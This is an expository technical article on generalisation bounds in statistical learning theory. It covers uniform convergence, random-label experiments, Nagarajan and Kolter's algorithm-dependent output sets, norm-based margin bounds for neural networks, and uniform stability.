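# Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence: generalisation bounds over the models a training procedure can return

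## Training error, test error and uniform convergence

Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence is a method in statistical learning theory for proving generalisation bounds, which are theorems that limit how far a trained model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Classical generalisation bounds hold for every model that a given architecture can express. Large neural networks can express almost any function, which makes those bounds too loose to be useful. Theorists therefore narrowed the claim to the models that a particular training procedure can return.

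### The quantities involved

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives a training sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, say photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, and returns a function from inputs to predictions. Any such function is a hypothesis, written $h$, whether training has produced it or merely could. The theory assumes that every example, old or new, comes independently from one unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction against the true label. In classification the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and all the numbers below use that loss. Two averages matter:

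$$\hat L_S(h) = \frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}, \qquad L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

Here $\hat L_S(h)$ is the training error, or empirical risk, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ is the test error, or population risk. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, use "generalization error" for the test error, while many other papers use it for the gap.

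Since $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, we cannot compute the test error exactly, but we can estimate it on a test set of examples that the algorithm never used. With 10,000 test examples, the estimate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Nagarajan (2021) argues in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that theorems are still useful because a test set shows that a model does well on unseen data but does not explain how training achieved this. A generalisation bound of the kind discussed here uses only the training sample, and its proof has to identify some property of the model or the algorithm that keeps the gap small.

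### Models fixed in advance and models chosen from the sample

Take a hypothesis that somebody wrote down before collecting any data. Its losses on the $n$ examples are independent draws whose mean is the test error, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches the test error as $n$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the rate. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat L_S(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

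With 60,000 examples, the size of the training set in MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), the two errors differ by at most 0.0055 with probability at least 95%.

The argument fails for a trained hypothesis because training picks it after looking at the sample. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions by coin toss. About six of them will get 16 or more right, so the best scorer will almost certainly have a training error of 20% or less, but its test error will be 50%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each hypothesis taken singly, but not for one chosen by its score. In the extreme case, a lookup table stores every training example and guesses on everything else, so its training error is zero whatever the data.

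Nagarajan describes the flaw in terms of misleading samples, on which a hypothesis's training and test error differ widely. For any fixed $h$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these samples have small total probability, but it does not identify them. The inequality therefore allows every sample $S$ to be misleading for the hypothesis that training picks from $S$.

Uniform convergence closes this hole by moving the words "for every hypothesis" inside the probability. A set of hypotheses $H$ satisfies a uniform convergence bound $\varepsilon$ at confidence $1-\delta$ if

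$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,\text{for every } h \in H:\ |\hat L_S(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

On a single draw of the sample, training and test error are now close for every member of $H$ at once, so they are close for the one the algorithm selects, however it selects it. The bound here is two-sided because it limits the absolute difference, whereas a one-sided bound limits only how far the test error exceeds the training error.

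### Counting hypotheses

For a finite set, the proof takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading sample for each hypothesis to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so a sample misleads about some member of $H$ with probability at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

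$$|\hat L_S(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the set only through its logarithm, so choosing from a moderately large set does not loosen it much. With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.009 for a set of 1,000 hypotheses, less than twice the bound for a single hypothesis.

A neural network with one million 32-bit parameters also defines a finite set, with at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ members. The logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million, which gives a bound of about 13.6. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is true but uninformative. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that an upper bound above 100% holds by definition, and the field calls such bounds vacuous. On the same 60,000 examples, the bound drops below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 5,400 parameters. Guaranteeing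 a gap of at most 0.1 for the million-parameter network would take more than a billion examples.

Part of the looseness comes from the union bound, which adds a separate failure probability for each network, even when two networks differ only in the last decimal place of their weights and the same samples give misleading training errors for both. Finer measures depend on the hypotheses' outputs on the data. The VC dimension of a set of two-class hypotheses, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. A set has uniform convergence at a rate that holds for all distributions exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite, and the bound then scales roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

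VC dimension need not follow the number of parameters. The one-parameter family of sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has infinite VC dimension, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. In networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, VC dimension does grow with the parameter count, and also with depth. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that with $W$ parameters in $L$ layers, it lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$.

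Rademacher complexity uses the inputs actually in the sample. For hypotheses with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, draw a random sign $\sigma_i$ for each example and ask how well the best member of $H$ can match the signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

A single hypothesis scores 0, since random signs agree with it half the time. A set that can reproduce every pattern of signs scores 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies the one-sided bound

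$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le \hat L_S(h) + \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At the sample size used above the last term is below 0.02, so almost everything depends on how well the set can fit noise.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) investigated that question experimentally with standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained as before with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. The step sizes were unchanged, and explicit regularisers, which penalise or limit complex models, were switched off.

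| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

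All four networks reached zero training error on the true labels. On random labels, which have no relation to the images, they fitted the training sample almost perfectly but did no better on new images than random guessing among the ten classes. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks still reached zero training error when random pixels replaced the images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

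Regularisers did not explain the difference between the two cases. On true labels, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images lowered the small Inception network's test error only from 14.25% to 10.95%. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels, but AlexNet did not.

Suppose a uniform convergence bound covers every function the Inception architecture can express. The network trained on random labels is one of those functions, and the gap between its training and test error is about 0.90, so the bound must be at least 0.90 on that task. VC dimension does not depend on the labels, and the Rademacher complexity of a set that can fit any labels is close to its maximum whatever the labels are. A bound based on either is therefore about as large on the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14. Proving a bound for the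 correctly labelled distribution alone does not help either. Someone could train a large enough network on the true sample plus a great many other images with wrong labels. That network would have almost no training error on the original sample but a very high test error, and a bound over the whole architecture would have to cover it too.

A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. The construction projects all inputs onto one line, which uses $d$ weights, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each projected point, which uses $n$ more. The first unit is then active on every point, the second on all but the first point, and so on. The activations form a triangular matrix with a nonzero diagonal, so one can solve exactly for the $n$ output weights. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10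 images at the resolution Zhang and colleagues used, this is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

### From the architecture to the training algorithm

Networks like these are overparameterised, meaning that they have many more parameters than training examples. A model with zero training error is called an interpolator, even when some of the labels it fits are noise. An overparameterised architecture usually contains a vast number of interpolators for the same sample. Some predict well on new data and others are useless, but all of them have zero training error. Something in training must favour some interpolators over others, and theorists call that preference the algorithm's implicit bias.

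In linear regression with more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues start SGD from zero, and since each step adds a multiple of some training input, the final weights are a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the exact fits. But a small norm does not reliably indicate low test error. On MNIST, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After wavelet preprocessing, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

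*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already presented experiments in which something other than network size controlled capacity, and suggested an implicit preference for small norms as the explanation. The margin is another candidate. An example's margin is the score the model gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Margin bounds depend on the labels and the trained model, and, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, the random-label result does not by itself rule them out.

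The most direct reply to the experiment is to leave out functions that training never reaches when measuring a network's capacity. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) uses the term effective capacity for the size of the subset that a learning procedure can reach. The simplest version of this reply fails on the paper's own data, because ordinary SGD did reach the memorising networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that deep networks do not have a simple model class "even in the effective sense".

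That conclusion applies to one fixed set used for every kind of data, but not to a set chosen for a single distribution. The networks that SGD returns on correctly labelled photographs may form a much smaller set, which need not include the networks that memorised scrambled labels. Some theorists analysed the algorithm's stability or used PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised predictors instead of working with sets of hypotheses. Nagarajan's formulation of algorithm-dependent uniform convergence still uses a set, but a smaller one. If training returns a member of some small set for most samples from the distribution, then uniform convergence over that set is enough to bound the trained model's generalisation gap. To compute such a bound, a theorist must find a property that the returned networks share, such as a limit on the norms of their weight matrices, and prove that the networks with that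 property form a small enough set.

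## The set of models a training procedure can return

A uniform convergence bound gets tighter as the set of hypotheses shrinks, but if the set leaves out models that training often returns, the bound no longer limits the trained model's error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, work out exactly how small the set can be. They define three numbers that each depend on the sample size $n$ and the allowed failure probability $\delta$.

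### Three definitions

$h_S$ denotes the hypothesis that training returns on the sample $S$. Nagarajan and Kolter hold constant any randomness that does not come from the data, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so each sample leads to exactly one hypothesis.

The number $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ describes the trained model alone. It is the smallest value for which

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,L_{\mathcal{D}}(h_S) - \hat L_S(h_S) \le \epsilon_{\text{gen}}\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

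So, except on a fraction $\delta$ of samples, the trained model's test error exceeds its training error by at most $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$.

The number $\epsilon_{\text{unif}}$ is the smallest two-sided uniform convergence bound that a set $H$ of hypotheses satisfies with probability at least $1-\delta$.

To get from there to a particular algorithm, we can rephrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$". It means that there is a collection $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ of samples, with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the statement holds for every sample in the collection. We can think of these as the typical samples. Now train on each of them and gather the results:

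$$H_\delta = \{\,h_S : S \in \mathcal{S}_\delta\,\}.$$

This is the output set. The number $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is the smallest value for which some choice of $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ gives

$$|L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - \hat L_S(h)| \le \epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}} \quad \text{for every } S\in\mathcal{S}_\delta \text{ and every } h \in H_\delta.$$

We can compare $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ using a table with a row for each typical sample and a column for the model trained on each typical sample. Each cell holds the difference between the model's test error and its error on the row's sample. $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ depends only on the diagonal cells, where the row's sample is the one the model was trained on, but $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ must be at least as large as every cell. Most off-diagonal cells are small, because the row's sample was usually not used to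 train the model and Hoeffding's inequality applies, but a single large cell makes $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ large.

The diagonal is part of the table, so $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ is never larger than $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$, and any bound on $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ also bounds the trained model's generalisation gap. This bound can be small even for a very large architecture. If training returned only 1,000 different networks across all typical samples, the finite-class bound on $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ would be about 0.009 for 60,000 examples, however many parameters the networks had.

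### Why no smaller fixed set works

Shrinking the set further, say to one hypothesis, would make the bound tiny. But a blog post by Locus Lab, Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that it would not be a valid bound on the error of the trained model, which is usually some other hypothesis.

No valid two-sided bound over a fixed set of models can be smaller than $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$. Suppose somebody chooses a set $H'$ before seeing any data and proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, training returns a member of $H'$ and every member of $H'$ has training and test errors within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The collection of samples on which both statements are true has probability at least $1-\delta$, and every model trained on one of these samples belongs to $H'$. The definition of $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ therefore allows this collection,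 so $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

The set has to be fixed because one that changes with the sample could contain only $h_S$. Uniform convergence over that set is the same as a small generalisation gap for the trained model, so we would still need another way to prove that the gap is small.

Nobody can compute the output set for a real task, because it contains the model that training returns on each sample the distribution could plausibly have produced, and a practitioner has only one sample from an unknown distribution. The definition also contains the test error, which the bound is supposed to limit. Even someone who knew the distribution would need a formula for the model that training returns on each sample. Such formulas exist for simple models but not for the deep networks that people use. $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is still useful because it is a lower limit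 on all the uniform convergence bounds that people can compute.

### Limits on the size of the weights

To get a bound that they can compute, theorists replace the output set with a larger set that has a simple description, usually a limit on the size of the weights. Linear classifiers show why this can work when counting parameters does not. Take two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, inputs of length at most $r$, and all weight vectors $w$ of length at most $B$. The Rademacher complexity of this set is

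$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sigma_i\, w\cdot x_i\Big] = \frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\Big\| \le \frac{Br}{\sqrt n}.$$

The equality holds because the best $w$ points in the same direction as the signed sum of the inputs. The inequality holds because random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so the signed sum has average length at most $r\sqrt n$. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

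This limits the scores $w\cdot x$, while we want to limit the number of mistakes. The standard link is the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for an example with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and falls in a straight line in between. Since its slope is $1/\gamma$, the complexity grows by at most that factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the set satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) \le \hat L_{S,\gamma}(w) + \frac{2Br}{\gamma\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

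where $\hat L_{S,\gamma}(w)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. For $r=1$, $B=10$, $\gamma=1$ and 60,000 examples, the middle term is about 0.08, whether the inputs have ten features or ten million.

### Spectrally normalised margin bounds

A deep network multiplies its input by weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ in turn, applying a ReLU after each one except the last. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far the network's scores can move when the input moves by one unit. A margin is therefore only meaningful relative to that product.

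Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this into a generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le \hat L_{S,\gamma}(h) + \tilde O\left(\frac{r\,C(h)}{\gamma\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$C(h) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|W_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

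The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the width. The $M_i$ are reference matrices that the theorist chooses before seeing the data, for example all zeros. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ is the sum, over the units in the layer, of the Euclidean distance between each unit's incoming weights and its reference weights.

The proof uses covering numbers because a plain union bound counts two almost identical networks separately. Bartlett and colleagues construct a finite list of networks such that every network in the set has nearly the same scores on the training inputs as some network on the list. The bound then depends on the length of the list. They construct the list layer by layer, and an error in approximating one layer passes through all the later layers, each of which can multiply the error by its spectral norm. The bound therefore contains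 the product of the spectral norms, which makes it very sensitive to depth. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, each extra layer at least doubles the bound.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by a simpler route. For a network with at most $m$ units in each layer, they prove that

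$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le \hat L_{S,\gamma}(h) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^2L^2m\ln(Lm)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\,\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2} + \ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Their main step is a lemma about small changes to the weights. If each $W_i$ changes by a matrix $U_i$ with $\|U_i\|_2 \le \|W_i\|_2/L$, the vector of scores moves by at most

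$$e\,r\left(\prod_i \|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_i\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

If the margins are large relative to the spectral norms, we can add random noise to the weights without changing the predictions. A PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy network therefore also holds for the original network.

The final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is never worse than this one, up to logarithmic factors, as both groups acknowledge. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with one that counts parameters. Even in the most favourable case, where $r\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/\gamma$ is about 1, their bound is smaller only if the ratio $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2$ is well below $m/L$. This ratio is 1 for a matrix that stretches only one direction and $m$ for an $m \times m$ matrix that stretches all directions equally. The bound therefore improves on parameter counting only if each layer acts mainly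 along a small share of its possible directions.

The reference matrices can also be the random starting weights, since these do not depend on the data. Nagarajan and Kolter write both bounds this way, with the distance from initialisation in place of the size of the weights. This makes a large difference for wide networks. Under a common initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of $2/m$, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units has a Frobenius norm of about 45 before training begins, and the norm grows as $\sqrt m$. Nagarajan and Kolter had found in earlier experiments that the distance from initialisation does not grow with width.

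Bartlett and colleagues tested whether these quantities distinguish networks that generalise from networks that memorise. They trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, using plain SGD without regularisation. The product of spectral norms correlated closely with the generalisation gap but kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The margins alone were similar for true and random labels, and the random labels were clearly harder only after the margins were divided by the network's complexity. However, the experiment only compares tasks, and a bound can rank tasks correctly while being far too large for all of them.

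### Using a norm measured after training

In the linear example, suppose that training returns a weight vector of length 9.3. We can't then set $B = 9.3$ in the formula, because the theorem applies only to a set chosen before the data arrived. Doing so would be the same mistake as applying Hoeffding's inequality to a hypothesis that training picked.

A union bound over a grid of possible sizes lets us choose $B$ after training. Before seeing the data, we apply the theorem to $B = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and give size $B$ the failure probability $\delta/(B(B+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$ because $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12} + \cdots = 1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds then hold, and after training we can use the one for the smallest $B$ that covers our weight vector, here $B = 10$. With $r = \gamma = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 60,000 examples, rounding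 up raises the middle term from 0.076 to 0.082, and the smaller failure probability raises the last term from 0.017 to 0.025. Measuring the norm after training therefore loosens the bound by about 0.014.

Bartlett and colleagues do this for $2L+2$ quantities at once: the margin, the overall size of the inputs, and two norms for each layer. Neyshabur and colleagues need a grid only for the geometric mean of the spectral norms, because moving a factor from one layer of a ReLU network to another doesn't change the function. They also show that the grid can be finite, because the theorem is trivially true when the spectral norms are very small or very large. If they are very small, no example reaches the margin, and if they are very large, the bound exceeds 1. For five layers and 60,000 examples, their formula gives a grid of about 15 values.

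Because of the grid, the bound holds without any proof about the training algorithm. If SGD returned a network with huge weights, the bound would be large but still true. The bound depends on the algorithm only through the norms of the network it returns. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their work lacks a proof that SGD finds networks with large margins on standard architectures.

### Very wide networks that stay near their starting weights

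For extremely wide networks, theorists have proved in advance how far training moves the weights. Each layer has so many units that each unit's weights need to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. The trained weights therefore stay in a small ball around their starting values, and that ball can serve as the set of hypotheses.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied the network

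$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

They set the output weights $a_j$ to random signs and leave them unchanged. They start the $w_j$ at very small random values and train them by gradient descent on the squared error, with inputs of length 1 and labels between $-1$ and $1$. Their result depends on an $n\times n$ matrix that describes how similar the training inputs are to one another:

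$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

The proof first limits how far the weights move. If they move only a little, few ReLU units switch on or off, so the network's predictions are almost linear in its weights. As in linear regression, gradient descent then finds approximately the exact fit that is closest to the starting point, and its distance from the start is about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, where $y$ is the list of training labels. Arora and colleagues then show that a ball of radius $B$ around the starting weights has Rademacher complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$, provided that no single unit moves far. Since the radius depends on the sample, the argument again takes a union bound over possible radii. The two steps together limit the test loss to

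$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(n/(\lambda_0\delta))/n}$, where $\lambda_0$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. The width has dropped out entirely, and we can calculate the main term from the training data without training a network.

The bound's main term distinguishes labels that follow a simple rule from random labels. Arora and colleagues prove that if the labels follow a linear rule $y = \beta\cdot x$ with $\|\beta\| = 1$, then $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most 3 for any sample size, so with 60,000 examples the main term is at most about 0.017. For random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of $H$. Every diagonal entry of $H$ is $\tfrac12$, so that sum is at least $2n$, and the main term is around 2 or more for any sample size. In experiments on two classes from MNIST and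 two from CIFAR, Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, and the main term rose along with the test error.

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for deep networks. Let $\tau$ be the largest distance that any layer's weight matrix may move from its starting value, measured in the Frobenius norm. If $\tau$ is small enough and the width $m$ large enough, then with high probability every network in this ball has a test error of at most

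$$2\,\mathcal{E}_S(h) + O\Big(L\,\tau\sqrt{m/n} + L^4\,\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\ln m}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_S$ is a smoothed version of the training error. The factor $\sqrt m$ looks harmful, but $\tau$ can shrink as the width grows. If each layer moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, the first term in the brackets no longer depends on the width, and the second falls roughly as $m^{-1/6}$. Cao and Gu criticise earlier bounds for relying on uniform convergence and ignoring the training algorithm. Their own theorem also holds for every network in a set on the same sample, so it is uniform convergence too, but over a set that they prove gradient descent stays inside.

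These proofs assume networks far wider than any that exist. The convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues build on requires a width of at least order $n^6$, which for 60,000 examples is about $5\times10^{28}$ units, before counting further factors. Cao and Gu need about $\epsilon^{-4}$ examples and a width of about $\epsilon^{-14}$, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee a test error of $\epsilon$. For an error of 10%, that is on the order of $10^4$ examples and $10^{14}$ units per layer. Cao and Gu also assume the classes are separated in a particular way. Arora and colleagues assume a two-layer network with one layer frozen, and that no two training inputs are parallel. Nagarajan and Kolter add that other width-independent bounds for two-layer networks rely on carefully chosen small learning rates or large batches.

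The width requirement also appears in a proof that doesn't use uniform convergence. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) instead analyses SGD that uses each training example only once. Each example is new to the network when SGD reaches it, so the network's losses during training measure its performance on unseen data. The number of examples needed falls from order $\epsilon^{-4}$ to order $\epsilon^{-2}$, but the width still has to be of order $n^7$, because the proof again requires a network that is almost linear in its weights.

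### Bounds that grow with the sample size

All the bounds in this family divide a norm by $\sqrt n$. They shrink at the expected rate if the norm stays the same as the sample grows, as it does for the linear rule in Arora and colleagues' analysis. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the norm stays the same in an ordinary network.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training has no natural end. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. They then calculated the bounds of Bartlett et al. and Neyshabur et al. with $\gamma = 10$, which keeps the training term at or below 0.01.

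The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. That product alone grows faster than the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, and both bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to about 30% of its previous value and makes the bounds more than six times larger. The older bounds based on VC dimension are much too large for such networks, but they shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

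In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, centring the ball somewhere other than the starting weights would not have stopped it from growing with $n$. They trained two networks from the same starting weights on independent samples, and the distance between the trained networks grew with $n$. Any ball that contains both networks must have a diameter of at least this distance. The distance grew even when the two runs used the same sample in a different order. Yet the networks on the straight line between two solutions all had about the same test error as the solutions themselves, so a norm bound counts this distance as complexity even though moving along the line makes little difference to accuracy.

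The growth depends strongly on the training settings, especially on the batch size:

| Network and training | Bounds change as | Test error changes as |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batch size 1 | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Batch size 32 | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.066}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ |

At a batch size of 32, the bounds did shrink with more data, though only about half as fast as the test error. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, smaller batches gave a slightly lower test error but made the bounds about 100 times larger. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the weight updates, which pushes the weights further from their starting values. Width mattered less, and the bounds grew as $n^{0.94}$ at width 128 and as $n^{0.79}$ at width 2,000.

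The growth is not specific to cross-entropy, which encourages weights to grow without limit. With squared error, which has a minimum at finite weights, both norms still grew at least as fast as $n^{0.3}$. Nagarajan and Kolter also tried setting $\gamma$ to the median margin, which already raises the training term to 0.5, but the remaining term still grew as $n^{0.48}$ because the median margin grew only as $n^{0.2}$. Locus Lab found that the bounds also grew on an artificial task in which the network has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, where no point is more unusual than any other. This counts against the explanation that larger samples contain more odd-looking digits, which take larger weights to fit. The group also trained on an extended version of MNIST, with up to 16 times as much data, and saw no end to the growth. It expects the growth to stop only when the network is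 no longer overparameterised.

These experiments use small images and synthetic data, and a batch size of 1 is unusual in practice, so they do not establish that norm bounds always grow with more data. But the bounds did not follow the test error in any of these settings. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements for a theory of generalisation. One is that its predictions should change with training set size in the same way as the true error. In practice, that error often falls as a power of $n$, with an exponent that depends mostly on the data and only weakly on the architecture.

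The ball also contains many networks that training never returns, so its growth alone does not prove that the output set is a problem. A better description of the returned networks might give a smaller set and a bound that shrinks. Nagarajan and Kolter ruled this out in some cases by constructing tasks where they could analyse the output set directly. In these tasks, $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ was close to 1 even though the trained models had almost no test error.

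## Stability, mutual information and PAC-Bayes bounds

All the bounds so far hold at once for every hypothesis in some set. Another approach, which needs no such set, is to measure how strongly the training algorithm's output depends on the sample. If the algorithm ignores the sample, its output has the same training and test error on average, and if the output depends on the sample only slightly, the two errors should still be close. In this section the loss can be any score of a model on an example, so training and test error are average losses, not necessarily error rates.

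### Uniform stability

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. Take two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single example, train on each, and compare the losses of the two trained models on some example $z$. The stability coefficient is the largest difference that can arise:

$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}} = \sup_{S,S',z}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_S, z) - \ell(h_{S'}, z)\big].$$

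The average is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the examples. An algorithm that always returns the same model has a coefficient of 0. A lookup table has a coefficient of 0.9 on a ten-class problem. It is always right on a stored example, but if we remove that example from the sample, it guesses wrong nine times out of ten.

The expected generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}$, and the proof takes one line. For each training example $z_i$, draw a fresh example $z_i'$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. Then

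$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(h_S) - \hat L_S(h_S)\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_S,z_i') - \ell(h_S,z_i)\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_S,z_i') - \ell(h_{S^{(i)}},z_i')\big] \le \epsilon_{\text{stab}}.$$

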